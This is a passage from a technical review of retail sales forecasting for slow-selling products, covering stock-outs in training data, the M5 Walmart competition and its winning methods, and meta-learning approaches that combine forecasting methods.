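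The trees had a big advantage because they forecast one day ahead using all sales up to the day before, while the networks forecast all 182 days at once. Hobor's team reports that the networks did no better with daily updates. But the team did not test the trees on forecasting all 182 days at once, which is what a retailer planning half a year ahead needs. The results therefore support boosted trees for next-day forecasts but provide little evidence about longer ones.

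Comparing tree models with each other is fairer. Sharing a model within each product group instead of across the whole category reduced RMSSE by 0.02 for XGBoost and 0.006 for LightGBM, so the choice hardly mattered for these products.

Filling the gaps was riskier. Hobor and colleagues estimated the missing values with a neural network, and in one product group the estimates varied far less than real sales, with a standard deviation of 0.53 units against 5.42 and a maximum of 23 units against 353. Training on the filled data more than doubled the error of the LightGBM models for single groups and raised XGBoost's by a quarter. It greatly improved the networks trained on the whole category, but they still did worse than trees trained on the unfilled data. For sparse groups, filling the gaps with zeros or the group median gave more accurate estimates than the alternatives.

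### Stock-outs in the training data

Salinas and colleagues warn that stock-outs not marked in the data can start a downward spiral of lower forecasts and smaller orders. In a global model, each unmarked day with an empty shelf also adds a training row that pairs a normal sales window with a target of zero. These rows lower the forecast for every product with a similar window, including those that never ran out.

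Recorded sales are especially likely to understate demand for slow sellers, because a store may keep only one unit on the shelf. Suppose customers want 0.1 units a day and the store takes seven days to replace the unit it sold. On average the unit sells after ten days and the shelf is then empty for seven, so the store records one sale every 17 days. That is 0.059 units a day, 41% below demand. No sale follows another within a week, so a function fitted to many such products will forecast zero for the week after each sale. This forecast is accurate if the store keeps stocking one unit, but it is useless for deciding whether to stock two.

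A retailer with stock records can treat out-of-stock days as missing. DeepAR leaves those days out of the training target, so the network isn't penalized for forecasting demand above zero. When a missing day's sales would be an input for the next day, the network uses a random draw from its own forecast instead. Seeger and colleagues illustrate the difference with an Amazon item that was out of stock for part of its history. The forecast dropped to zero when they ignored the stock-out, but when they treated those days as missing, the model kept forecasting demand and its uncertainty grew.

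Dropping the days when a product ran out of stock does not remove all of the bias. Stock runs out more often when demand is high, so the remaining days have lower demand than average. In *FreshRetailNet-50K*, stock-outs were more common at deeper discounts. The paper therefore estimates the missing demand instead of dropping those days. It trains networks to estimate demand during out-of-stock hours from the product's sales in other hours, discounts, the weather and the calendar. It then adds up the hours and trains forecasting models on the resulting daily demand.

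The table shows the TFT's errors in forecasting the next seven days, measured only on days when the products were in stock. A negative bias means the forecasts were too low. TimesNet and iTransformer are the networks that filled in the missing demand.

| Products | Measure | Trained on raw sales | Filled by TimesNet | Filled by iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Bias | −7.4% | +2.6% | +0.6% |
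| All | Absolute error | 31.8% | 29.0% | 29.3% |
| High sellers | Bias | −11.5% | +0.9% | +0.9% |
| High sellers | Absolute error | 28.0% | 23.0% | 23.7% |
| Low sellers | Bias | −1.7% | +7.8% | +0.2% |
| Low sellers | Absolute error | 37.0% | 37.3% | 37.0% |

All of the improvement came from the high sellers. For the low sellers, the raw data caused little bias, and filling in demand left the error unchanged or slightly worse. DLinear, when trained on demand filled in by TimesNet, over-forecast them by 12.4%. Even these low sellers sell faster than vacuum-cleaner bags. For a product that sells 0.1 units a day, a forecaster who knew the true rate would still have an absolute error of about 180% of sales, nearly five times the error in the table.

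## What the M5 competition on Walmart sales showed

Damato's team ran its shared models with default settings and without prices. Entrants in the M5 competition, held from March to June 2020, had product prices and a calendar of events, and the $100,000 in prizes gave them a reason to tune their models heavily. The main contest drew 5,507 teams. Because prize winners had to explain their methods, the results are a good record of what shared models could do for retail sales in 2020.

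### Two contests on the same sales

Kaggle, a website that runs data-science competitions, hosted M5. Entrants forecast 42,840 daily series, and 30,490 of these each covered one product in one store. The rest were sums of those series at 11 higher levels, from one product across all ten stores up to the total for all products and stores. The products were foods, household goods and hobby items from seven departments, and the stores were in California, Texas and Wisconsin.

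Besides past sales, entrants received each store's weekly prices, a list of holidays and sporting events, and the days on which each state let shoppers pay with food stamps. They forecast 28 days ahead. The organisers used one four-week period for a public leaderboard and then released its sales. They ranked the final entries on the next four weeks, from 23 May to 19 June 2016, whose sales no entrant had seen.

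In the point contest, entrants forecast the expected daily sales of each product in each store, and the organisers added these up to get forecasts for the higher levels. *The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) describes the quantile contest, in which entrants forecast nine quantiles of every series at every level.

### How little slow products counted

The point-forecast contest was scored with a weighted RMSSE that gave each of the 12 aggregation levels equal weight. The 30,490 product-store series together therefore accounted for one twelfth of the score, the same share as the single series for total sales.

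Within a level, the organisers weighted each series by its sales in dollars over the last 28 days before the forecast. A product that sold 30 units a day at $4 counted 280 times as much as one that sold three units at that price over the whole 28 days. A product that sold nothing in that period had no weight, however badly an entrant forecast it. In the gamma-distributed group used in earlier examples, 17% of products would have had no weight.

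Makridakis and colleagues defend the weights by arguing that a retailer cares most about the series that bring in the most money. That is reasonable for a retailer, but the weights make M5 a weak test of forecasts for products like vacuum-cleaner bags, and they gave entrants who wanted to win little reason to work on those forecasts.

### How the leading point forecasts worked

The winner, YeonJun Im, was an undergraduate at a South Korean university. He used only LightGBM models:

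1. He built a table with one row per product, store and day. The inputs were past sales, prices, the calendar, events, food-stamp days and identifiers.
2. He split the table in three ways: by store (10 groups), by store and category (30 groups) and by store and department (70 groups).
3. He fitted two models to each of the 110 groups, which made 220 in total. The recursive model used its own forecasts for earlier days as if they were sales. The direct model used only sales already known on the day of the forecast.
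4. He trained all of them with the Tweedie loss.
5. Each product-store series belongs to one group of each kind, so it had six forecasts. He averaged them with equal weights.

He tested the design on the last four 28-day periods before the forecast, looking at both the average error and how much the errors varied. The recursive models were more accurate on average but less stable, so he kept both kinds. Wellens, Udenio and Boute report in *Transfer learning for hierarchical forecasting* that he started from a notebook another entrant had shared publicly during the contest, and that the finished ensemble contained 660,000 decision trees.

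Matthias Anderer, the runner-up, used forecasts of total sales to correct his product forecasts. He fitted one LightGBM model per store, using basic calendar and price inputs but no past sales. He then trained an N-BEATS network on past sales alone to forecast the five highest levels of aggregation. He adjusted the product forecasts with five different multipliers, so that their sums followed the trend the network forecast, and averaged the five versions.

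Such a correction matters far more at the top of the hierarchy than at the bottom. Suppose that 1,000 products each sell an average of 0.1 units a day at random and a model forecasts 0.09 for all of them. The shortfall raises the root mean squared error by only 0.05% for any one product, but by 41% for the total, which averages 100 units a day. This is because the products' random variations partly cancel out, while the shortfalls add up. A multiplier that removes the shortfall can therefore improve an entry's ranking while barely changing the forecasts for slow products.

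The third-placed team averaged the forecasts of 43 DeepAR-style recurrent neural networks, trained with a modified Tweedie loss on about 100 inputs. The fourth fitted a LightGBM model for each store and each week of the forecast. The fifth fitted one per department, then rescaled the results so that average sales in each store's department matched the previous 28 days. All five teams' models learned from data across hundreds or thousands of products, each in a somewhat different way.

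### Large gains at the top, small ones at the bottom

The organisers compared entries with 24 standard methods. The best of these methods overall was exponential smoothing. Software chose a suitable version for each product-store series, and the forecasts for higher levels were sums of the product-store forecasts. The table gives the weighted RMSSE at each level.

| Level | Series | Exponential smoothing | Winner | Runner-up | Winner's reduction in error |
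|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 0.426 | 0.199 | 0.186 | 53% |
| State | 3 | 0.514 | 0.310 | 0.294 | 40% |
| Store | 10 | 0.580 | 0.400 | 0.416 | 31% |
| Category | 3 | 0.478 | 0.277 | 0.246 | 42% |
| Department | 7 | 0.557 | 0.365 | 0.349 | 34% |
| State and category | 9 | 0.577 | 0.390 | 0.381 | 32% |
| State and department | 21 | 0.654 | 0.474 | 0.481 | 28% |
| Store and category | 30 | 0.643 | 0.480 | 0.497 | 25% |
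| Store and department | 70 | 0.728 | 0.573 | 0.594 | 21% |
| Product | 3,049 | 1.012 | 0.966 | 1.023 | 4.5% |
| Product and state | 9,147 | 0.969 | 0.929 | 0.964 | 4.1% |
| Product and store | 30,490 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.907 | 3.4% |
| All levels | 42,840 | 0.671 | 0.520 | 0.528 | 22.4% |

The winner's overall error reduction of 22.4% is the figure people usually quote, but it is a poor guide to product-store forecasts. At the product-store level the reduction was 3.4%, which accounted for under 2% of the winner's overall lead. The runner-up scored 0.907 at that level, slightly worse than the 0.905 the organisers got by averaging two exponential-smoothing forecasts, one built up from the products and one split down from the total.

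At the product-store level, some entries that finished lower overall did better than the winner, which came 11th. The best score among the top 50 teams was 0.875, shared by the teams placed third and sixth overall. The methods designed for intermittent series were close behind, with 0.919 for the Syntetos–Boylan approximation, 0.926 for Croston's method and 0.928 for TSB.

The organisers also ranked the top 50 teams and the exponential-smoothing benchmark on each series separately and averaged the ranks. This average ignores dollar sales, so slow-selling products count as much as popular ones. The competition's winner came 13th among the teams, and the runner-up came 47th, behind exponential smoothing.

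The gains were small partly because little improvement was possible. If a product sells at random at a constant average rate of 0.1 units a day, knowing the true rate would give an RMSSE only 2.5% lower than exponential smoothing with a weight of 0.1. But for total sales over four weeks, knowing the rate would reduce the error by 36%. M5 added up sales across products and stores but never over time. So a 3.4% lower error on daily sales could go with a much better four-week order quantity, or with no improvement for slow products if the gain came from the fast ones.

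The organisers fitted two machine-learning benchmarks both to each series separately and to all series together, which allows a cleaner comparison of shared and separate models. At the product-store level, a small neural network scored 0.943 when fitted separately and 0.920 when shared, an improvement of 2.4%. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, improved by 0.9%. The shared versions also received each product's average demand interval and the variability of its sale sizes as inputs, so sharing may not account for all of the improvement. Neither method was more accurate than exponential smoothing.

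In another comparison, calendar information did not improve product-store forecasts. The organisers forecast total sales with exponential smoothing and split the result among products using fixed shares. Adding events and food-stamp days cut the error by 25.5% for total sales but raised it by 0.2% for product-store sales. The test did not include prices, and fixed shares change every product's forecast by the same percentage, so a model that learned separate responses for food and hobby goods might do better.

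At the lowest levels, errors grew over the 28 days and were larger at weekends. Makridakis and colleagues take the weekend errors as a sign that even the top entries missed part of the weekly pattern. That may be right, but random variation grows with sales, so even a perfect forecast would have larger errors on busy days.

### The quantile contest and the Lokad model

The nine quantiles were the median and the ends of the ranges that should contain 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% of outcomes. For a product that sells at random, averaging 0.1 units a day, seven of the nine are zero and the other two are one unit. As in the point contest, each aggregation level had the same weight. A team from Lokad, a supply-chain software company, used no machine learning and came sixth of 909 overall and first at the product-store level.

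de Rezende, Egert and colleagues (2021), in *A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales*, describe the model. It multiplies a level for each product-store series, which drifts over time, by seasonal factors:

1. For each day, multiply the factors for the month, the weekday, the day of the month and any event into one number, l.
2. Set the mean of that day's sales to z × l, where z is the current level.
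3. Treat sales as a draw from a negative binomial distribution with that mean and a variance of (1 + θ) times the mean.
4. After observing sales of y, update the level: new z = α × y ÷ l + (1 − α) × old z.
5. To forecast, simulate 10,000 possible futures day by day, as DeepAR does, updating the level after each simulated day, and read the quantiles off the results.

Suppose z is 0.10, α is 0.05 and the Saturday factor is 1.2. If one unit sells on a Saturday, the level rises to 0.137. It would rise to 0.151 if the unit sold on a day with a factor of 0.9, because a sale on a quiet day is stronger evidence of demand.

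The level, the smoothing weight α and the dispersion θ are local. The team chose them for each series by trying many combinations and keeping the one that made the past sales most probable. The seasonal factors are shared by all products in the same department and store. For the Tuesday factor, for example, the team divided the department's average Tuesday sales in that store by its average sales on all days. This is Withycombe's group index again, so fast sellers dominate it. The food-stamp days depended on the state.

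Products in the same store and department shared 19 factors for months and weekdays. This meant estimating 1,330 parameters for the 70 store-department combinations, instead of about 579,000 for the individual product-store series.

The model did not shrink a product's sales rate or dispersion toward those of its group. It estimated both from the product's own sales, even when there were only ten. Its first place is therefore evidence for sharing seasonal patterns and using a count distribution, but not for or against pooling sales rates, which might have improved the model further.

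Joannes Vermorel, Lokad's chief executive, argues in his lecture *Number One at the SKU Level in the M5 Forecasting Competition* that the more complex entries cannot have found any pattern beyond season, level, spread and drift, or they would have beaten his team's model by a wide margin. This conclusion is too strong, because random variation hides most differences between forecasts at the SKU level, and a useful pattern in slow products would barely change a score that gives them so little weight.

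Vermorel also says that no contender gained from using prices, which his team's model ignored. But Makridakis and colleagues report that leading teams, including the one that placed fourth in the point contest, found several price inputs important. Damato and colleagues later found that a small global network outperformed local models on the M5 data, but those local models had no shared seasonal factors, so that test is not conclusive either.

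The Lokad model did less well at higher levels. For sales of a product across a state or the country, the team added up simulated sales from different stores as if they were independent, which understates the uncertainty when the same weather or holiday affects all the stores. For the nine levels above that, the team applied the model directly to the summed series. Vermorel suspects that a two-parameter distribution is right for sparse series and too rigid for dense ones, but he says his team has not tested this.

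The model's rank alone does not show how far ahead it was at the product-store level. In its 2020 announcement, Lokad described the first six teams overall as extremely close, with the winner a few per cent ahead.

### Earlier retail contests on Kaggle

Bojer and Meldgaard (2020), in *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions*, reviewed six earlier contests like M5 that ended between 2014 and 2018, four of them in retail. They compared the leading entries with a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the sales from the same point in the previous season. The table shows the error of the first- and 50th-placed entries as a fraction of the naive forecast's error.

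| Contest | What teams forecast | Series | First place | 50th place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales (2014) | Weekly dollar sales of departments | 3,331 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Walmart stormy weather (2015) | Daily units by product and store | 255 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Rossmann (2015) | Daily dollar sales of stores | 1,115 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Corporación Favorita (2018) | Daily units by product and store | about 210,000 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

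Only two of the contests concern single products, and the one from Favorita, an Ecuadorian grocery chain, is much closer to M5. Its winner cut the naive forecast's error by 60%. That is a much larger reduction than any at the bottom level of M5, but the two contests measured error differently, and the naive forecast is a poor one for slow products. For a product whose sales vary randomly around a steady average, forecasting that average would give a root mean squared error 29% lower than repeating last week's sales. In M5, the winner's error for individual products in individual stores was 25% below the seasonal naive forecast's and only 3.4% below that of exponential smoothing.

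The winners of the two oldest contests divided the work much as Lokad did. The winner of the 2014 Walmart contest extracted patterns common to all stores' sales of a department, used them to remove noise from each series, and forecast each cleaned series separately. The winner of the stormy-weather contest estimated a separate baseline for each series, then fitted one regression to all the deviations from the baselines to capture the effects of weekends, holidays and weather. The weather data helped very little, even though entrants had the actual weather rather than a forecast.

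Global models became the dominant approach from the Rossmann competition onward. The Rossmann winner used boosted trees with inputs such as moving averages and the number of days until the next promotion. The Favorita winner averaged boosted trees and neural networks, and trained some of them separately for each of the 16 days ahead. It used only the latest one, three or five months of data and discarded most of the history. Dropping older data makes sense for groceries whose sales keep trending, but five months contain only about 15 sales of a product that sells 0.1 units a day, so it would discard much of what a forecaster knows about a slow product.

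Bojer and Meldgaard could not say how any of these entries did on slow sellers, because Kaggle does not release the test data of such contests and nobody can split the scores by sales volume without it. Before M5 began, they correctly predicted from these contests that global models, mainly averages of boosted trees and neural networks, would win it.

### One retailer, one month, many attempts

M5 covers ten stores of one company. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* compares its series with those of Corporación Favorita and a large Greek supermarket chain and finds only minor differences, which makes it more likely that the results carry over to other grocers. However, it compares the statistical features of the series, not forecast accuracy. Makridakis and colleagues also cite a study of daily product sales at a Greek retailer, in which some machine-learning methods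 beat Croston's method and its variants, especially when trained across series.

The single test month is a bigger problem for the ranking than for the broad result. All 42,840 series cover the same four weeks, so they share the same general rise or fall in sales. A multiplier that raises the total forecast by 5% scores well only if sales grew by about that much that month. Teams also had trouble identifying their own best forecasts. At some point in the contest, 672 of them submitted a forecast that would have beaten exponential smoothing, but only 415 chose one as their final entry.

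Some forecasters attributed part of the outcome to luck. For *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022) interviewed seven leading researchers, one of whom said the top few entries were so close that different random starting values might have changed the winner. They also surveyed 17 experts on why machine learning had won for the first time. Most pointed to the data set, and few thought machine learning's success was a coincidence.

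Copying the top entries would take a lot of work. Teams made 88,136 submissions, and 92% of the teams still finished behind exponential smoothing. *Blending gradient boosted trees and neural networks for point and probabilistic forecasting* (Nasios and Vogklis, 2023) describes an entry that reached the gold-medal range in both contests. Nasios and Vogklis devised about 80 inputs, trained two kinds of boosted-tree model and two kinds of neural network, and tuned them on three separate periods, one of them 52 weeks before the final test month. They say that using three periods made multipliers like the runner-up's unnecessary. A retailer that fits LightGBM once with standard settings should not expect the winner's 3.4%, let alone the 22.4%.

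Because M5 has no stock records, both contests rewarded forecasts of sales, not demand. If a shelf was empty for the test month, the best possible forecast was zero. The third-placed team gave its networks an input for runs of days without sales, which lets a model learn that a long run of zeros tends to continue, whether the cause is low demand or an empty shelf. The gains at product level may therefore come partly from predicting stock-outs.

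Vermorel raises the same objection. He adds that M5 has no information on displays and other promotions that don't change the price, and that it leaves out product launches because every product had at least five years of history. The claim about launches is wrong as he states it, since many products went on sale partway through the period. But M5 could not include a product with no past sales, because the RMSSE divides by the variation in the product's history, so the competition offers no evidence about forecasts made before launch.

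### Cheaper versions of the winner's models

Retailers also worried about cost. Wellens and colleagues calculate that scaling the winning design to Walmart's 10,500 stores would take 231,000 models, even with only 3,049 products in each store. They tested a way to reduce the work, using the winner's ten recursive store models:

1. Train one model per state instead of one per store, on a random sample of rows no larger than one store's data.
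2. Copy the state's model to each of its stores.
3. Keep every rule by which the trees split the data, and recalculate only the value that each final branch outputs, using the last year of that store's sales.

This is transfer learning, the reuse of a model trained for one task as the starting point for another. It cut training time by 23–26% with about the same overall accuracy. Skipping the third step cut training time by about 70% but made the forecasts 5% less accurate. The state models had no inputs that identified the store, so without the third step, two stores with the same recent sales, prices and calendar got the same forecast.

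The adapted models did better than the originals at the highest levels of aggregation and worse at the lowest, by at most 0.95%. This loss is small, but the winner beat exponential smoothing by only 3.4% at the product-store level.

For slow products, the savings may not justify even that. In an example from Wellens and colleagues, a retailer with 1,000 stores and 100,000 products in each would spend about $686,000 a year on computing to retrain an ensemble like the winner's every two weeks, and transfer learning would save about $171,000. The full computing cost is less than one cent a year per product-store series. Staff time to build and check the models would probably cost far more.

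## Learning which forecasting methods to combine for each product

The M5 winner averaged six forecasts with equal weights for each product in each store. Separate weights for each product might do better, because exponential smoothing may suit one product and boosted trees another. A low-volume product's own sales cannot show which method suits it, but past forecasts for thousands of other products might. The most common form of meta-learning in forecasting trains a model on those past forecasts to choose or weight the methods, called base forecasters, for each product.

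### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A plain average of several forecasts needs no training, and it is the baseline that any meta-learner has to beat. As with forecasts from different clusterings, it helps most when the methods err in different directions. Li, Li and Kang (2023), in *Forecasting large collections of time series*, a review of this field, give the formula for any weights w that sum to one:

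squared error of the combination = weighted average of the methods' squared errors − sum over all pairs of wᵢ × wⱼ × (forecast i − forecast j)²

Suppose a product sells 10 units and two methods forecast 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. With equal weights, the combined forecast is 10.5, and its squared error is only 0.25. The difference of 6.25 is the product of the two weights, 0.25, times the squared gap between the forecasts, 25.

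The second term is small when the methods forecast nearly the same thing. Averaging two equally accurate methods cuts the squared error by 5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.9, and by 0.5% if the correlation is 0.99. Any two sensible forecasts for a slow product have highly correlated errors, because both errors include the same random variation in sales. For example, if a product sells 0.1 units a day and two methods each typically miss the true rate by 0.03, independently of each other, averaging them lowers the squared error by 0.4% for single days and by 11% for the 30-day total.

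Unequal weights can do better than equal weights if some methods are more accurate than others. But the weights have to be estimated, and the estimation error often cancels out more than the accuracy they would gain. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. Li, Kang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations* that the classical ways of estimating weights from a single series can fail for slow products. These methods invert a matrix of the variances and covariances of past errors from the methods being combined, and when many errors are exactly zero, the matrix often has no inverse. The weights then have to be estimated from many series at once.

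### Learning weights from many series

The general procedure has five steps:

1. Take a large set of series and hold out the most recent stretch of each, such as the last 28 days.
2. Fit every base forecaster to the remaining history, forecast the held-out stretch and record each method's error.
3. Describe each shortened history by a list of numbers, called features, such as the share of zeros or the strength of the trend.
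4. Train a model, the meta-learner, to turn a series' features into a choice of method or a set of weights.
5. For a new series, compute the features, run the chosen base forecasters on the full history and combine their forecasts.

The meta-learner is a global model, but unlike the models in earlier sections, it learns across products which methods tend to work for which kind of record. The base forecasters estimate the sales rate. Two products with the same features get the same weights, even if their forecasts differ.

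FFORMS (feature-based forecast model selection) picks one method per series. Talagala, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos (2022), in *Meta-learning how to forecast time series*, label each training series with the method that had the lowest error, then train a random forest to predict the label from 25 features for non-seasonal series and 30 for seasonal ones. They also add simulated series to the training set. On the M1 and M3 competition data, the accuracy of FFORMS was comparable to that of several standard methods. Its main advantage is speed, because all the slow work happens in advance and a new series needs only one method.

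FFORMA, for feature-based forecast model averaging, weights all the methods instead. Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *FFORMA*, entered it in the M4 competition and came second. It computes 42 features per series, and boosted trees turn them into one score for each of nine methods. A softmax function then makes the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Training minimises this total over all series n and methods i:

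Σₙ Σᵢ (weight of method i given the features of series n) × (error of method i on series n)

*FRANS* (2022), a later variant in which a neural network produces the features, reports that FFORMA was about 10% more accurate than selecting a single method. Removing any one base forecaster lowered its accuracy by less than 1%.

### What the two losses reward

FFORMS minimises the number of wrong labels, so a method that wins narrowly counts the same as one that wins by a large margin. This is a problem for slow sellers, because a forecast that is too low often wins over a short held-out period. For a product that sells 0.05 units a day, a forecast of half that rate beats a forecast of the true rate in 59% of 28-day periods. Most such products therefore get the wrong label, and a classifier trained on a million of them would learn to choose the forecast that is 50% too low.

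FFORMA's loss accounts for the size of the errors. Forecasting the true rate gives a slightly lower squared error on average, because the low forecast has larger errors in the months when several units sell. Across 1,000 such products the difference is about nine standard deviations from zero, so the meta-learner can learn to favor the true rate even though it can't be identified as better from any single product.

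But FFORMA's loss covers only the first term of the formula for a combination's squared error. In the example with forecasts of 8 and 13, the loss for a weight w on the first method is 4w + 9(1 − w), which is lowest when the first method gets all the weight. The best combination gives the first method 60% of the weight and forecasts exactly 10. Because the loss is linear in the weights, a fully trained FFORMA would also pick one method for each kind of series. Its weights probably stay spread out because training stops early.

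There are two ways around this. The meta-learner can predict every method's error and derive the weights from those predictions. *FFORMPP* (2019) describes a version of this idea, motivated by the fact that a single label discards information about the other methods. Alternatively, training can minimise the error of the combined forecast, as in the main retail study.

### A test on weekly grocery sales

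Ma and Fildes (2020), in *Retail sales forecasting with meta-learning*, ran the first test of meta-learning on retail product sales. They used weekly US data from the market-research company IRI, covering milk, beer, mayonnaise, yogurt, coffee and laundry detergent in 100 randomly chosen stores. They divided 153 weeks of records into 15 overlapping 55-week windows, each starting seven weeks after the previous one. In each window, they fitted the base forecasters to the first 48 weeks and forecast the last seven. They trained the meta-learner on the first ten windows, with 83,944 series, and tested it on the last five, with 36,194.

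Five of the nine base forecasters were local: exponential smoothing, two regressions with prices and promotions, a support vector machine and a small neural network. The other four were global: a regression, a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees. Ma and Fildes divided each method's mean absolute error on each series by that of exponential smoothing, then took the geometric mean of the ratios. On the test data, boosted trees scored 0.847 and the random forest 0.837, while the best local method scored 0.869. The small neural network scored 0.970 when they fitted it to each series separately and 0.860 when they fitted it to all the series together.

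Their meta-learner is a neural network that computes its own features. One part processes the 48 weeks of sales and another processes prices, displays, advertising and calendar events, including those planned for the seven weeks ahead. A softmax layer turns the result into nine weights. Training minimises the squared error of the combined forecast, which is divided for each series by the base forecasters' average squared error so that hard-to-forecast products and fast sellers don't dominate.

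The table compares this network with simpler alternatives, using boosted trees as the benchmark.

| How the forecast was made | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Network that learns its own features | 0.968 |
| The same network, reading only past sales | 0.970 |
| Network given 27 standard features | 0.970 |
| FFORMA with price and promotion features | 0.974 |
| FFORMA with sales features only | 0.977 |
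| One set of unequal weights, from past accuracy | 0.978 |
| Weights from predicted errors | 0.979 |
| Learned weights, global methods only | 0.982 |
| Equal weights on all nine methods | 0.986 |
| Learned weights, local methods only | 0.995 |
| Equal weights on the four best methods | 0.996 |
| Network that picks one method per series | 1.050 |

Combining the methods with weights that varied by product improved on boosted trees by 3.2%. Equal weights accounted for 1.4 percentage points of that gain, using past accuracy to set the same weights for every product added 0.8, and letting the weights vary by product added the last 1.0. The random forest did slightly better than boosted trees on the test data, so the gain over it was only about 2%.

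Picking a single method for each series was 5% worse than using boosted trees for everything. Exponential smoothing had the highest average error of the nine base forecasters, but it was the best method for more series than any other. A classifier trained on labels of the best method learns how often each method wins but not how large its errors are when it loses, which was also the problem in the slow-seller example. However, a survey, *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods* (2025), cites a retail study by Ulrich and others in which a classifier beat each individual method and improved profits. Whether picking works must depend on how much the methods differ and on what the labels measure.

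Mixing local and global methods mattered more than the design of the meta-learner. The four best base methods were all versions of boosted trees and random forests, and averaging them gained only 0.4% because they make nearly the same errors. Averaging all nine base methods, including some much weaker ones, gained more. The meta-learning network beat boosted trees by 3.2% when it combined local and global methods, by 1.8% with only global methods, and by 0.5% with only local ones.

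Most of the improvement came in promotion weeks, when the network beat boosted trees by 5.0%, compared with 1.6% in other weeks. It gained 5.3% on milk but only 1.4% on beer, and Ma and Fildes report that it helped less in slow-moving categories. The gain was 2.5% for products the store had not sold in the training periods and 3.4% for the rest, but even these new products had a full window of sales for fitting the base forecasters.

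These results don't cover products that rarely sell. The series averaged 33 units a week in the training data and 23 in the test data. Ma and Fildes also left out products with gaps in their sales, because the data contain no stock records and a gap could mean either a stock-out or intermittent demand. A product that sells 0.1 units a day has no sales in half of all weeks, so a rule like this removes practically every low-volume product.

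### Combining methods for intermittent series

Li and colleagues adapted FFORMA to series with many zeros. Their pool has 12 local methods, including Croston's method, the Syntetos–Boylan approximation and TSB. Two others add up sales over longer periods, forecast the totals, and split those forecasts back into the original periods. One of these, IMAPA, is itself an equal-weight combination of forecasts from several period lengths.

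The meta-learner was tested with two kinds of input. The first is a set of nine features chosen for intermittent series, including ADI, CV², the share of zeros and the number of consecutive zeros at the end. The second is based on how much the methods' forecasts differ, rather than on features of the sales history. For each of the 66 pairs of methods, it is the average squared difference between their forecasts, divided by the square of the product's average sales.

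The table shows RMSSE on the M5 product-store series, grouped by demand class. Every series counts equally here, so the scores are lower than those in the competition, which weighted series by dollar sales.

| Method | Smooth (2,028 series) | Erratic (897) | Lumpy (5,359) | Intermittent (22,206) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAPA, the best single method | 0.842 | 0.832 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.804 |
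| Equal weights | 0.865 | 0.816 | 0.773 | 0.813 | 0.809 |
| FFORMA with its 42 features | 0.775 | 0.739 | 0.747 | 0.809 | 0.801 |
| Nine intermittency features | 0.783 | 0.746 | 0.745 | 0.792 | 0.783 |
| Gaps between forecasts | 0.776 | 0.743 | 0.741 | 0.790 | 0.779 |
| M5 winner | 0.774 | 0.743 | 0.734 | 0.785 | 0.774 |

Using only past sales and simple local methods, the best meta-learner scored within 1% of the M5 winner's 220 boosted-tree models, which also used price and calendar data. The comparison somewhat favors the meta-learner, because the winner was aiming instead for the best dollar-weighted score over all 12 levels.

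The gains shrink as sales become rarer. Compared with IMAPA, the best learned combination cut the error by 8% for smooth series and 11% for erratic ones, but by only 4% for lumpy series and 2% for intermittent ones, which make up nearly three quarters of the M5 series. FFORMA's standard features did slightly worse than IMAPA on the intermittent series, and equal weights did worse still.

The improvement was larger for the upper quantiles. Li and colleagues made quantile forecasts by adding the quantiles of each method's past errors to its forecast, and trained a separate set of weights for each quantile. The version that uses gaps between forecasts had a pinball loss 9% below the best single method's at the 75% quantile and 14% below it at the 97.5% quantile. Part of the improvement may come from correcting crude quantile forecasts, since adding the same error distribution to every forecast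 ignores much of what is known about slow-selling products.

### A score that favours forecasting zero

The most striking gain was on the Royal Air Force spare parts, the sparsest data. For forecasts three months ahead, the learned combination had an RMSSE of 0.359, 22% below the best single method's 0.461. The error measure probably explains much of this gain.

Squared error is lowest when the forecast equals the true average. RMSSE, however, takes the square root for each series before averaging across series, and that changes the best forecast when test periods are short. Suppose a part has a 10% chance of selling one unit each month. In 73% of three-month test periods it sells nothing, and a forecast of 0.1 gets an error while a forecast of zero gets none. When a unit does sell, the forecast of 0.1 is only a little better. Averaged over many such parts, forecasting zero scores much better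 than forecasting the true rate, and the advantage fades as the test period gets longer:

| Months ahead | Zero forecast against the true rate, calculated | Best learned combination against the best single method, spare parts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% lower error | 22% lower |
| 6 | 15% lower | 14% lower |
| 12 | 4% lower | 7% lower |

Two other results also suggest that the meta-learner learned to forecast close to zero, which the match alone doesn't prove. The pool includes the naive method, which repeats the last month's sales and so forecasts zero for most spare parts. When Li and colleagues removed the worst-performing methods from the pool, the 12-month error rose from 0.562 to 0.600, and they concluded that the naive methods made an important contribution on highly intermittent data. On pinball loss, which involves no square root, the combinations beat the best single method by only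 0.2% to 2.3% at four quantiles from 75% to 99.5%.

This problem affects the M5 results less. For a product that sells 0.1 units a day, forecasting the true rate still scores about 3% better than forecasting zero over a 28-day test, but for one that sells once every 50 days, forecasting zero scores 10% better. A retailer that trains a meta-learner on its slowest products should therefore add up the squared errors across products before taking any root.

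### Routers that run only one or two methods

Newer studies try to avoid running every base forecaster on every series. In *Intelligent Routing for Sparse Demand Forecasting*, Zhang (2025) trained models to pick one of seven methods for each of Favorita's product-store series, in which 57% of days had no sales on average. One router was a LightGBM model with 34 features, and another was a neural network that took raw sales as input. Zhang trained them on 19,646 series and tested them on 5,000 others. The neural network cut the error by up to 11.8% compared with single models and produced forecasts 4.67 times as fast.

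Two things weaken this result for slow sellers. The pool's two neural networks had only 100 training iterations, so some of the competing methods were poor. Also, the error measure, from the original Favorita contest, is computed on log(sales + 1). For a product that sells an average of 0.1 units a day at random, the forecast that minimises the expected error is 0.070, which is 30% too low. A router trained on labels from this measure will tend to favour methods that under-forecast slow products.

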